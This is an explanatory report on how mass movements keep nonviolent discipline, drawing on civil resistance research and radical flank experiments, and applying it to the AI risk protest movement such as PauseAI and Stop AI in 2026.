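# How mass movements maintain nonviolent discipline, and what it means for AI risk advocacy

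## Nonviolent discipline and the AI risk movement

Nonviolent action, which scholars also call civil resistance, is political struggle outside normal institutions that uses no physical violence. Examples include marches, strikes, boycotts and sit-ins. Gene Sharp, the theorist whose books shaped the field, described it as a technique for "applying power in a conflict without the use of violence". *Making or Breaking Nonviolent Discipline in Civil Resistance Movements* (Pinckney, 2016) bases its definition on Sharp's. The definition also excludes passivity, so people who dislike a law but stay at home have not taken nonviolent action.

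Nonviolent discipline is the degree to which a movement's participants refrain from violence and threats of violence. Pinckney opens with two examples. In 1930, followers of Mohandas Gandhi walked in lines towards the Dharasana Salt Works in India while soldiers beat them, and they did not strike back or turn back. In 1960, Black students in Nashville, Tennessee, sat at "Whites Only" lunch counters and kept studying while white patrons pulled some of them off their chairs and put out cigarettes on their bodies. The students had practised for this in workshops.

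Repression is action by the state or an opponent that makes protest harder or riskier, such as arrests, beatings, prosecutions and surveillance. At Dharasana and in Nashville, the violence discredited the people who used it. Researchers call this backfire, meaning that the repressor loses support by repressing peaceful protesters. Backfire depends heavily on discipline, because once protesters hit back, the authorities can portray them as dangerous and bystanders accept force more readily.

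The Nashville students trained together before their sit-ins. A large movement with open membership has no such control over who acts in its name, but violence by a few can change how the public, the press and the state treat everyone else in it.

### Discipline as a matter of degree

Sharp used the phrase "nonviolent discipline" broadly, for "adherence to certain minimum standards of behavior". Those standards included refraining from violence, following leaders' directions and putting up with the dull chores of organising. In much of the later literature, the phrase means only refraining from physical violence, and Pinckney defines this narrower sense precisely at two levels.

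A person maintains nonviolent discipline by refraining from physical violence, or the threat of it, against people or property. Any violent act is a breach, so Pinckney counts both breaking a window and shooting a police officer, but treats the shooting as far more serious.

The second level is the campaign, a series of connected actions in pursuit of one political aim. A movement may contain several campaigns. A campaign's discipline is the sum of its participants' individual choices, and it falls as more of them turn violent and as their violence becomes more frequent and more intense. If two people in a march of ten thousand throw bottles, discipline is still very high. It drops if two hundred people throw bottles, or if the same two throw petrol bombs.

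Pinckney places campaigns on a continuum from almost perfect discipline to armed insurgency, with a region somewhere along it where "nonviolent" stops being a fair description of the whole campaign. Pinckney gives two reasons for not simply dividing campaigns into those that kept their discipline and those that lost it. If a single violent act disqualifies a campaign, hardly any major campaign in history qualifies, and any looser cut-off is arbitrary. Mitchell (2023), in a doctoral thesis, likewise concluded that researchers can observe and measure nonviolent discipline. Treating discipline as a matter of degree lets organisers ask what raises or lowers it, rather than assume that the first violent act has ended it.

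People disagree about what counts as violence. The peace researcher Johan Galtung defined it broadly enough to cover any influence that keeps people below their physical and mental potential, which would include poverty and discrimination. Some activists use a narrower definition that excludes property damage, and many Palestinians have argued that throwing stones at soldiers is symbolic protest because it is unlikely to hurt them. Pinckney counts both as violence because acts that do little harm can still look threatening. That definition settles how to measure discipline, but not whether a given movement should forbid property damage.

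### Principle and strategy

People may agree to keep a movement nonviolent for different reasons. Principled nonviolence rests on conviction. Gandhi regarded it as a spiritual practice and a way of discovering truth, as well as a method of struggle. Martin Luther King Jr. asked resisters to avoid "internal violence of the spirit" as well as external violence, and saw reconciliation with the opponent as the goal. Pragmatic nonviolence, which most writers associate with Sharp, rests on the belief that the method can win political change whether or not its users are morally committed to it.

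In Gandhi's tradition, a breach of nonviolent discipline is a moral failure that damages the movement's identity, even if it happens to win a concession. In Sharp's, it is a political mistake because it alienates possible allies and gives the state a justification for repression. Leaders in both traditions will normally tell followers to refrain from violence. But as Pinckney points out, a leader whose reasons are purely strategic may tolerate a breach that seems to help. A strategic commitment to nonviolence therefore depends on leaders continuing to judge that violence would hurt the movement.

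Real campaigns mix ethical and strategic reasons for nonviolence. Gandhi thought about strategy, and Sharp did not dismiss ethics. Pacifists have not led many of the large campaigns. "Most pacifists do not practice nonviolent resistance", the organiser and writer George Lakey observed, and most people who do practise it are not pacifists. This helps an open movement, because its organisers can hardly examine everyone's convictions, but they can set a standard of conduct that participants have either ethical or strategic reasons to keep.

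### Splinters, provocateurs and lone attackers

People with very different ties to a movement can commit violence in its name, and a measure that restrains some of them may have no effect on others.

A splinter is a faction that leaves or defies a movement's organisations, often over tactics. Its members are usually sincere, and organisers can often find someone in it to talk to. The political scientist Wendy Pearlman, as summarised by Pinckney, argues that fragmentation itself encourages violence, because rival groups compete for recruits and attention by using increasingly extreme tactics. Organisers can negotiate with a splinter, expel it or publicly dissociate themselves from it. They may also be able to rely on its internal brakes, the practices members use to limit their own group's violence. A splinter often belongs to the movement's radical flank, the part with more extreme tactics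 or demands than the mainstream, but a radical flank need not be violent.

An agent provocateur secretly works for an opponent or the state and encourages a group to break the law or use violence. Organisers have nothing to negotiate with such a person, whose aim is to cause these breaches of discipline. An informant secretly reports on a group from inside, and may also incite. Organisers can rarely prove that a particular member is either, and hunting for agents can itself do damage. They do better with a rule that stops anyone who proposes violence, whatever the motive, and with marshals, who are trained volunteers that guide a crowd, calm conflict and uphold an event's rules.

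A lone attacker commits violence for a cause without direction or help from an organisation. Expulsion means little to somebody who never joined, or who joined only an online forum, and marshals cannot guard places where there is no demonstration. Prevention depends on acquaintances who notice early that a person is in trouble and know whom to tell. Writers sometimes use the word "spoiler" for anyone, sincere or hostile, whose actions wreck a movement's nonviolent strategy, but this groups together people who require different responses from organisers.

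### The AI risk movement in December 2026

The AI risk movement consists of the groups and supporters who publicly seek to slow, pause, ban or regulate advanced AI because of its dangers. For years, people worried about these dangers worked mostly out of public view, in AI companies, government offices and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (November 2025) described a shift over the previous two years towards protests, hunger strikes and public campaigning. Nonviolent discipline is a current concern for these campaigners because of two incidents reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after a murder threat, and in April 2026 someone tried to firebomb its chief executive's home.

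**PauseAI** is the most international of the groups. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is now PauseAI's largest single funder, had published the open letter that inspired the group's name. PauseAI's first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By February 2026, PauseAI (2026) described itself as active in more than 14 countries. It wants a pause in the development of the most advanced AI systems, leading to binding international regulation, and it keeps to lawful means. The British branch, PauseAI UK, has marched and leafleted. *One Year of PauseAI UK*, by the branch's director (Miller, 2026), also lists two conferences and an open letter signed by 63 politicians.

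**PauseAI US** is a separate organisation with the same central demand. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, is its founder and executive director. The group holds demonstrations and also has meetings in Congress. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they accept its proposed solutions. De Simone also wants to keep the issue from becoming partisan, as climate change did in the United States. Elmore has said that the group's protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". According to Goldman, the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging.

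Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both formerly involved in PauseAI, started **Stop AI** in 2024 after a quarrel over civil disobedience, the open and deliberate breaking of law as protest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The dispute was about legality rather than violence; Gandhi's salt campaign broke the law on a huge scale and is still a model of nonviolent discipline. Stop AI opposes the building of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and has mainly protested at company offices in San Francisco. Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and in December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders are committed to nonviolence. It had five co-leaders in April 2026; Goldman gives no membership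 figure.

Elmore and one of those co-leaders, Valerie Sizemore, show how this movement also mixes principle with strategy. Elmore defended her group's work to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means", which is close to an argument of principle. Sizemore gave a practical reason, that nonviolent organising matters more after an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

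**Stop the AI Race** had held a protest in San Francisco by March 2026, and Stop AI took part. The group wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to stop developing frontier models, the most advanced ones, if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. This demand is narrower than a general pause. On 11 July its supporters marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. The condition brought in at least one marcher, Sloan (2026), who praised the demand's elegance in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* and would not have joined a march against AI in general. In November the group turned to governments. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* carried a call for a march on 14 November, with the French group Pause IA, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to ask the two presidents for an agreement to end the AI arms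 race. The organisers announced marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day.

Opposition to data centres overlaps with the AI risk movement but starts from different complaints. In north Devon, residents are fighting a large data centre and battery site near Great Torrington because of its water use and what they regard as sham consultation. In Brick Lane, east London, campaigners object that another data centre will take land in a borough short of housing. Pull the Plug, which PauseAI still called new in February 2026, links such local fights to the wider argument about AI in Britain. It describes itself as a "non-violent grassroots movement". It focuses on present harms, including surveillance, misinformation and the environmental impact of data centres, and asks for regulation and democratic oversight. PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together that February. "We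 do not agree on everything," PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

Some AI safety advocates distrust the alliance. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, warned in Transformer's earlier article that passionate newcomers with a poor grasp of the problem would overwhelm the movement, citing the dispute over data-centre water use as an example. The alliance also makes nonviolent discipline harder to maintain, because people at a joint march may not belong to any of the groups that organised it and may never have read any group's rules.

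### How many people take part

The clearest record of growth comes from London. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. Miller writes that in mid-2025 the group's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50. The joint march of 28 February 2026 drew more than 300 by PauseAI's count, and the group called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account of the same day, reports "thousands". The lower figure is more credible because organisers have little reason to undercount their own march.

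Reports also differ on turnout at the next large march, which PauseAI organised. It went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a dispatch from London by Turkey's state news agency, puts turnout in the hundreds. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, from the news site Auton AI News (Mills, 2026), both put it at about a thousand. These sources support only an estimate of hundreds, perhaps close to a thousand.

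Royle and Mills agree that hundreds of people joined the March Against the Machines, which Pull the Plug organised on 5 December. The left-wing paper *Socialist Worker* had a reporter there, and Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, writes that the crowd included 35 people who came by coach from north Devon. Mills adds that the police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. On the same day, several hundred people joined a PauseAI demonstration in Stockholm, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of Swedish news reports.

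These crowds are small compared with those in the campaigns that scholars of civil resistance study, but many more people have some tie to the movement. Foot reports that tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and a public warning of human extinction from the departing Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Organisers can brief a few hundred marchers and put marshals among them. They know far less about supporters who have only filled in a form or who post on PauseAI's public chat server on Discord.

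## What violence by a few does to public support and to success

An attack by a supporter whom no organiser has met can change public opinion in several ways at once. People may think worse of the attacker and any group behind the attack, and worse or better of moderate groups with the same aims. They may also change their minds about the policy these groups want. Researchers have measured each of these outcomes and often found that they change differently. For example, the public can come to despise a violent faction while hardly changing its view of the policy. A movement's success depends on more than public opinion, because governments also respond to its size and to what they could lose by resisting it.

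### How violence costs a movement support

Peaceful protest is less risky to join than violent protest. It is usually legal, the police are less likely to use force, and friends are less likely to take a participant for an extremist. *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, a research review by Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues, gives these lower risks as one reason why peaceful protest attracts more sympathisers. It cites a study that used machine learning to find violence in photographs tweeted from protests in Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela. Fewer people came to the protests that followed when the photographs showed protesters being violent.

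Violence also makes protesters harder to identify with. People tend to support groups whose members seem reasonable and similar to themselves, and they feel less connection with protesters whose tactics they think are immoral. Even people who already agree with the cause can react this way.

Violence by a few also makes repression easier to justify. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm et al., 2024) cites research that linked a radical flank to a higher likelihood of repression, against moderates as well as radicals. In Britain, nonviolent disruption had a similar effect. The climate group Just Stop Oil blocked roads and interrupted sporting events from 2022 to 2025, and Conservative ministers cited it to justify tougher protest laws. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that only 29 per cent of people favoured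 prison for "non-violent but disruptive protest" when the question named no group. But in a 2024 survey, a majority welcomed the sentences that Just Stop Oil activists had received. The surveys asked different questions in different years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a group's bad reputation makes harsh treatment more acceptable.

Violence by a movement also makes repression of it much less likely to backfire. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) tested a related idea by giving 1,698 people in Germany one of three invented news reports about climate protesters in Berlin. The protesters demonstrated in a park, blocked a street, or blocked the street and were attacked by an angry driver. On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the action was 8.0 for the park demonstration, 5.9 for the blockade, and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack, so being attacked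 won the protesters no extra support. The researchers kept the attack mild for ethical reasons, and scenes as brutal as those at Dharasana might still have moved people. But if an attack on protesters who only sit in a road can fail to win them support, protesters who throw bottles can hardly expect repression to help them.

### The contrast effect

Violence by a few might also help the moderates. Haines writes in *Radical Flank Effects* that radical groups can help the reputation and effectiveness of moderate ones, harm them, or do both. Haines first studied the American civil rights movement, examining the funding of its organisations between 1957 and 1970. Later scholars count that work as evidence that Black militancy helped the moderate groups.

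Psychologists attribute the benefit to contrast. After reading about activists who smash windows, people see a group that marches and lobbies politicians as mild, so they feel closer to it and support it more than if they had read about it alone. The opposite process is assimilation, or guilt by association, in which readers see both groups as one movement and blame everyone in it for the broken windows.

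Radicals' effect on support for moderates may depend on whether the public sees them as separate groups. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, expect moderates to benefit more from the contrast when they openly dissociate themselves from the radicals. They expect the benefit to shrink, and perhaps reverse, when opponents persuade the public that the two are the same organisation or close allies.

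### Campaigns that won and campaigns that lost

The best-known figures on success come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All had "maximalist" aims, such as overthrowing a government, expelling an occupier or seceding from a state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan explained the gap mainly by participation. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people from more parts of society, which gave them more ways to put pressure on a regime and win over its soldiers and officials.

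That comparison is between mostly peaceful campaigns and armed ones, so it doesn't show what a violent minority does to an otherwise peaceful campaign, which is the usual problem for organisers of an open movement. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) examined 106 primarily nonviolent campaigns from the same dataset. It found no sign that a simultaneous armed struggle helped a campaign win. It did find that armed struggle harmed campaigns indirectly, because campaigns alongside one tended to have fewer participants.

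According to the War Prevention Initiative's summary of the study, mass participation was the strongest determinant of success. Violent flanks overall had no significant effect, but those that emerged from within a nonviolent campaign appeared to reduce its chances of success. A splinter group may therefore do more damage than a separate guerrilla army fighting the same government.

Chenoweth and Schock found that violent flanks both helped and hurt the larger nonviolent campaigns in the Philippines between 1983 and 1986 and in South Africa between 1983 and 1994. Political benefits tended to come in the short term, while the long-term results were much harder to predict. They concluded that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks, "but seldom because of them".

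Some researchers have found the opposite. Shuman and colleagues cite an analysis of many movements in which those with a violent flank were more likely to achieve their policy goals than wholly nonviolent ones. They cite another in which governments were more likely to make concessions to moderates when violent groups shared the moderates' aims. Cause and effect are hard to separate in all such comparisons. Activists may turn to violence because a peaceful campaign is failing, which makes the violence look more harmful than it was. They may also turn to violence to get attention when a moderate group is gaining support, and the violence will then look helpful.

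Omar Wasow partly avoided this problem in a 2020 study of Black-led protest in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violent protests of 1968 on that year's presidential election. Rain keeps people off the streets and is unrelated to local politics, so comparing wetter and drier places comes closer to a natural experiment. Wasow estimated that violent protests caused a 1.5 to 7.9 per cent shift among white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency. In counties near nonviolent protests, by contrast, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent.

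Wasow also traced how this happened. Peaceful protest, especially when police or vigilantes attacked it, led newspapers and politicians to talk about civil rights. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked instead about "social control", meaning crime and disorder. Riots in the 1960s did win attention, but much of it went to the riots themselves rather than to civil rights. This complicates a common defence of rioting, that it is needed to make the media pay attention. Black Lives Matter activists quoted in *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention* made that argument, though they also worried that riots would damage the movement's image.

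Dasch and colleagues describe two similar findings on a smaller scale: the US Green Party received fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage, and an unexpected riot during Barcelona's anti-austerity protests reduced support for the movement.

### Experiments with extreme and violent tactics

Experiments give researchers more control over cause and effect but are less realistic. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six, with 3,399 participants, to study what they called the "activist's dilemma", in which the actions that attract the most publicity may also drive supporters away. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as "harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The category therefore includes blocking traffic as well as vandalism.

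Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, reports that extreme tactics consistently lowered support for movements on the left and the right, even among people who sympathised with the movement. Support for the policy or cause could fall too. After learning of extreme protests against Donald Trump, participants supported the protesters' cause less and became more willing to support Trump.

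People in those experiments judged a movement by its extreme protesters. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments, with 2,772 people in total, that also asked participants to judge a moderate group. In one, 1,116 people first read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that its members blocked the offices of meat producers, threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second animal rights group, which held peaceful demonstrations.

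On a seven-point scale, the radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 and raised support for the peaceful group from 5.01 to 5.25. The radical group lost about four times as much support as the peaceful group gained.

The other experiment, on climate activism, had 1,656 participants. The radical activists damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to sign its petition or attend its events rose from 49 to 53. Republicans, Democrats and independents reacted similarly. Radical demands without radical tactics made little difference to how people saw the moderates. Support for wider goals, such as climate policy, did not fall in either experiment, but Simpson and colleagues did not report a rise.

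The researchers acknowledge that their design favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, under different names, and no politician or newspaper told them that the groups were the same. The climate experiment also found slight evidence of guilt by association. The remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderate group was negative after the researchers controlled for how popular participants believed that group to be.

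Dasch and colleagues tested the effect before they knew of these results. They compared movements made up of two groups that were both peaceful, both violent, or one of each. This let them measure how the contrast affects support for the violent group as well as the peaceful one. In their British study, 485 people read about student groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. The violent group harassed people, and its demonstration injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group was 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was also peaceful and 4.12 when the other group was violent, a gain of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Being paired with a peaceful group did not significantly reduce support for the violent group, which was unpopular in both cases.

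Their American study, with 455 participants, had nearly the opposite result. The groups opposed fracking, and the violent one rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. The peaceful group's gain, from 3.56 to 3.83, was not statistically significant, although people who already sympathised with environmental causes did support it more. The violent group scored 2.70 when its partner was also violent and 1.91 when its partner was peaceful.

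Dasch and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the difference. Readers of the American article learned that the two groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. If that is the reason, moderates gain least from a violent group that has broken away from their own movement. This explanation would fit the campaign data, in which violent flanks from inside a campaign looked the most harmful, but nobody has tested it directly.

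The effect of violence may also depend on what people have already seen in the news. In experiments published in 2026, exposure to violent protests by Donald Trump's Make America Great Again movement reduced support for it among its staunchest supporters. Exposure to violent Black Lives Matter protests had almost no effect on support for that movement. *The push of political violence* attributes the difference to novelty, since conservative media had shown little violence by Trump's movement, while coverage had saturated the public with violence at Black Lives Matter protests. If this is right, a movement without a reputation for violence has more to lose from its first incidents than one that already has such a reputation.

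The more severe the violence, the less anyone can rely on the contrast effect. Neither Simpson's team nor Dasch's had participants read about a killing or an attempted murder. In a 2025 review of radical flank research, Chamberlain and Madsen found many positive effects, but judged that with violence "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely". According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a summary from the University of Hamburg, the backlash often reaches moderate groups too. Moderate groups can benefit from a radical ally the public dislikes, but only if the public finds the radical group's concerns understandable and doesn't see its actions as crossing a moral boundary, as violence against people does.

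### Disruption without violence

Much of the real-world evidence that a radical flank can help concerns groups that inconvenienced people without hurting them. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway that circles London. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports a survey of 1,415 members of the public, conducted around the time of the blockade, that asked about Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organisation. People who were more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more (p = 0.004) and identify with it more (p = 0.007). Such low p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not measure the size of the effect. Berglund and colleagues write that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

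Just Stop Oil stayed unpopular. Berglund and colleagues found that 16 per cent of the public viewed it favourably, while 82 per cent agreed that climate change was an important issue, and public concern about the climate held steady throughout its campaign. In the summer of 2023 the public turned against the group's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences in the North Sea, but opinion had swung back by February 2025. The researchers think that the Conservative government's arguments about energy security caused the temporary change. Few people could have been reacting to the demand itself, since only 17 of 250 respondents in a smaller survey could state it accurately.

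The German readers in Joly's experiment also separated the tactic from the policy. Those who read about the street blockade disliked it, but they supported the protesters' demands as much as those who read about the park demonstration. The blockade did not change their feelings about other climate groups either, so the experiment showed neither contrast nor guilt by association. Nylund and colleagues found that extreme climate protests reduced support for the movement but raised people's concern about the climate and their intentions to act, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

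These effects may not last. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets. It used a language model to rate how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, whose demonstrations were mostly authorised, and tested whether the ratings changed with coverage of Last Generation, whose members blocked traffic and committed vandalism. To allow for other trends, it compared the results with the effect of coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

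Within 30-day periods, more coverage of Last Generation coincided with more favourable articles about Fridays for Future in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Readers' comments became more favourable to Fridays for Future on left-leaning sites and less favourable on right-leaning ones. Over longer periods the benefit disappeared, and comments on left-leaning sites were less favourable than expected from the comparison. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, but the study suggests that any help moderates get from a radical flank is brief and comes mostly from people on their own side.

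### Objections and replies

Some violent protests have been followed by the changes protesters wanted. The Los Angeles riots of 1992 killed 63 people and caused more than $1 billion in damage. Yet support for local policy reforms rose in the referendums soon afterwards, particularly among people who had been closer to the violence. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives who lived near both peaceful and violent protests became more supportive of the movement's policy goals than those who lived near only peaceful protests or none.

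Shuman and colleagues offer an explanation for these results. People who oppose a movement don't want to join it, but they may accept a policy change to end a disturbance. They need a reason to think concessions will work, such as a moderate group that would call off the protests if its demands were met. This explanation implies that the effect should have limits, and the evidence shows some. The 2020 effect appeared only in relatively liberal counties, within a movement that was overwhelmingly nonviolent. Among Israelis exposed to Palestinian violence, one study found more support for concessions and another found harsher attitudes.

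Organisers can also create pressure without violence. When researchers compared lawful protest, nonviolent disruption and violence in an experiment, nonviolent disruption did most to increase support for policy change among people who had resisted it. So the case that opponents respond to disruption is reasonably good, but it supports sit-ins and strikes more than riots.

Critics of Chenoweth and Stephan's data, including the political scientist Alexei Anisin, object to sorting campaigns into violent and nonviolent because many of those counted as nonviolent included riots, stone-throwing or arson. Pinckney's point that hardly any major campaign has been free of violence supports this objection. If the critics are right, the 53 per cent success rate for nonviolent campaigns includes some with imperfect discipline, so it cannot show that one riot ruins a campaign's chances. Chenoweth and Schock's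 later study only partly addresses the objection, because it examined armed struggles, not unarmed crowds throwing stones. In the original data, unarmed mass campaigns still succeeded more often than armed ones.

The list of campaigns is probably incomplete as well. A peaceful movement that collapses within weeks may go unrecorded, and leaving out such failures would make nonviolence look more successful than it is. Early failures by armed groups can also go unrecorded, and researchers do not know how far the missing cases distort the comparison. The average for a whole century is also a poor guide to a campaign's chances today. In a later count, published in 2020, Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones.

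Another worry is publication bias. Scholars may be reluctant to write, and journals to print, a paper concluding that violence works. Nobody can rule this out, but many uncomfortable findings have been published, including the studies of Los Angeles and of violent flanks that appeared to win concessions. Simpson and colleagues registered hypotheses in both directions before their climate experiment, then published a result favorable to radicals. Joly and colleagues also registered their plan in advance and published several null results. If bias exists, it has not kept such work out of print, though it may still affect how often researchers ask the question and how they phrase the answers.

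Most of the campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's data tried to bring down a government or end an occupation, so the results may not apply to movements that want a new law. Separate research on policy movements in democracies supports a narrower conclusion. Violence reliably makes the people who commit it less popular. It sometimes slightly raises support for moderate groups, under conditions that those groups' opponents will try to remove. Its effect on support for the policy ranges from harmful to occasionally helpful. Most of this research comes from Western countries and concerns the climate, animals or race, so how far it applies to AI policy is a matter of judgement.

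## Why some participants turn to violence

Violence usually reduces support for a movement, but the whole movement shares that loss. A person deciding whether to throw a stone also thinks about arrest, friends in the crowd and whether peaceful protest is achieving anything. Pinckney put these considerations into a simple mathematical model to connect earlier writers' piecemeal advice on discipline, then tested several of the model's predictions.

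### One participant's choice

Pinckney imagines a person at an anti-government demonstration in a country that is not a democracy. The organisers have asked everyone to stay peaceful. The person has some preference for each kind of action, written *b*, which depends on temperament, culture, training and beliefs about what works. The state may repress either kind of action, with probability *p* and severity *r*. The campaign may respond too, and *s* stands for its response, which is positive for a reward and negative for a punishment. Praise from friends counts as a reward, and guilt at breaking a promise counts as a punishment. With *nv* for nonviolent action and *v* for violent action, the person stays nonviolent when

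bₙᵥ – pₙᵥ(rₙᵥ) + pₙᵥ(sₙᵥ) > bᵥ – pᵥ(rᵥ) + pᵥ(sᵥ)

A hypothetical person slightly prefers violence, with a *b* of 6 for violent action and 5 for nonviolent action. Repression has a severity of 10 in either case, and the campaign neither rewards nor punishes anyone. The state represses 12 per cent of nonviolent acts and 70 per cent of violent ones. Nonviolent action is worth 5 − (0.12 × 10), or 3.8, and violent action is worth 6 − (0.70 × 10), or −1, so the person stays nonviolent despite preferring violence.

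Suppose the state starts to repress peaceful acts as often as violent ones. The value of peaceful action drops to 5 − 7, or −2, while violence is still worth −1. The person switches to violence once the state represses more than 60 per cent of peaceful acts. Violence would also be worth 1 more than peaceful action if the state repressed only 12 per cent of acts of either kind. The person's choice therefore depends on how differently the state treats peaceful and violent protesters, and if it treats them alike, the person follows their own preference.

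The campaign has to close the gap of 1 with its own rewards and punishments. Pinckney multiplies the state's response and the campaign's response by the same *p*, so at 0.70 the reward for staying peaceful and the punishment for violence must together exceed about 1.43. This simplification overstates the organisers' ability to identify offenders. Police have cameras and powers of arrest, whereas the organisers of an open march may never learn who threw a bottle. If they identify only one offender in ten, the punishment has to exceed 10 to deter this person, harsher than the state's.

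Most voluntary movements can't punish anyone that severely, but they can try to persuade people that peaceful action works or that violence is wrong. They can also make repression less likely by cancelling a risky event or replacing a sit-in with a boycott or a stay-at-home strike. Pinckney accepts that some people want violence so much that none of this will stop them.

The model treats each person as deciding alone, but Pinckney suggests that people also copy those around them. Staying calm is easier in a calm crowd, and a few violent people may set off others. The threshold of 0.60 in the example would then shift from minute to minute with the behaviour of people nearby.

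### Repression and concessions in fourteen countries

Pinckney tested the predictions on nearly 18,000 actions by anti-government campaigns between 1991 and 2012 in 14 countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and Ukraine. Each entry in the dataset, which Pinckney helped to build, records one kind of action by one group on one day, so a ten-day strike counts as ten actions. About half of the actions were violent, and armed groups carried out many of those. The main analyses left out primarily violent campaigns and periods of democratic rule, which left between about 4,800 and 6,000 actions.

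Governments repressed 12 per cent of nonviolent actions and almost 70 per cent of violent or partly violent ones. These are the probabilities used in the invented example. On average, protesters had a strong reason to stay peaceful, but the rates varied widely between places and periods.

For each action, Pinckney calculated what share of the previous 25 nonviolent actions in the country the government had repressed. If it had repressed none of them, the predicted chance that the next action would stay nonviolent was about 98 per cent. If it had repressed all of them, the chance fell to 79 per cent.

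Repression of the most recent action had no significant effect on nonviolent discipline, which fell only when repression continued over ten or more actions. Pinckney concludes that protesters were responding to a worsening situation rather than lashing out, and that organisers may have weeks or months to change their plans before discipline breaks down.

Pinckney expected concessions to strengthen discipline by showing that peaceful protest works. Governments rarely made any, conceding something after 2.5 per cent of nonviolent actions and 0.5 per cent of violent or partly violent ones. When they did, discipline fell. The predicted chance of staying nonviolent was almost 40 per cent lower at the highest level of recent concessions in the data than with no recent concessions. That comparison uses an extreme case, since most campaigns won little or nothing, but the pattern remained when Pinckney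 removed the most unusual observations.

Nobody knows why this happens. Leaders may grow overconfident after a success and relax their training or their rules about who can take part. A concession may also dull the shared anger that held the movement together. Or it may split the movement, because moderates accept the offer and leave, while those who want more remain. Research on groups seeking self-determination supports this last explanation and suggests organisers should agree in advance on what they will do if they win part of what they want.

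A score for diversity of age, sex, class, religion and five other characteristics did not clearly predict whether protesters stayed peaceful. Pinckney had expected mixed crowds to be more peaceful, partly because people find it harder to hate police officers or officials they know. Personal ties did restrain the police in Serbia in 2000, where some officers said they had refused to fire because their own children were in the crowd. Organisers have other good reasons to want a broad movement, but they cannot rely on diversity to keep it peaceful.

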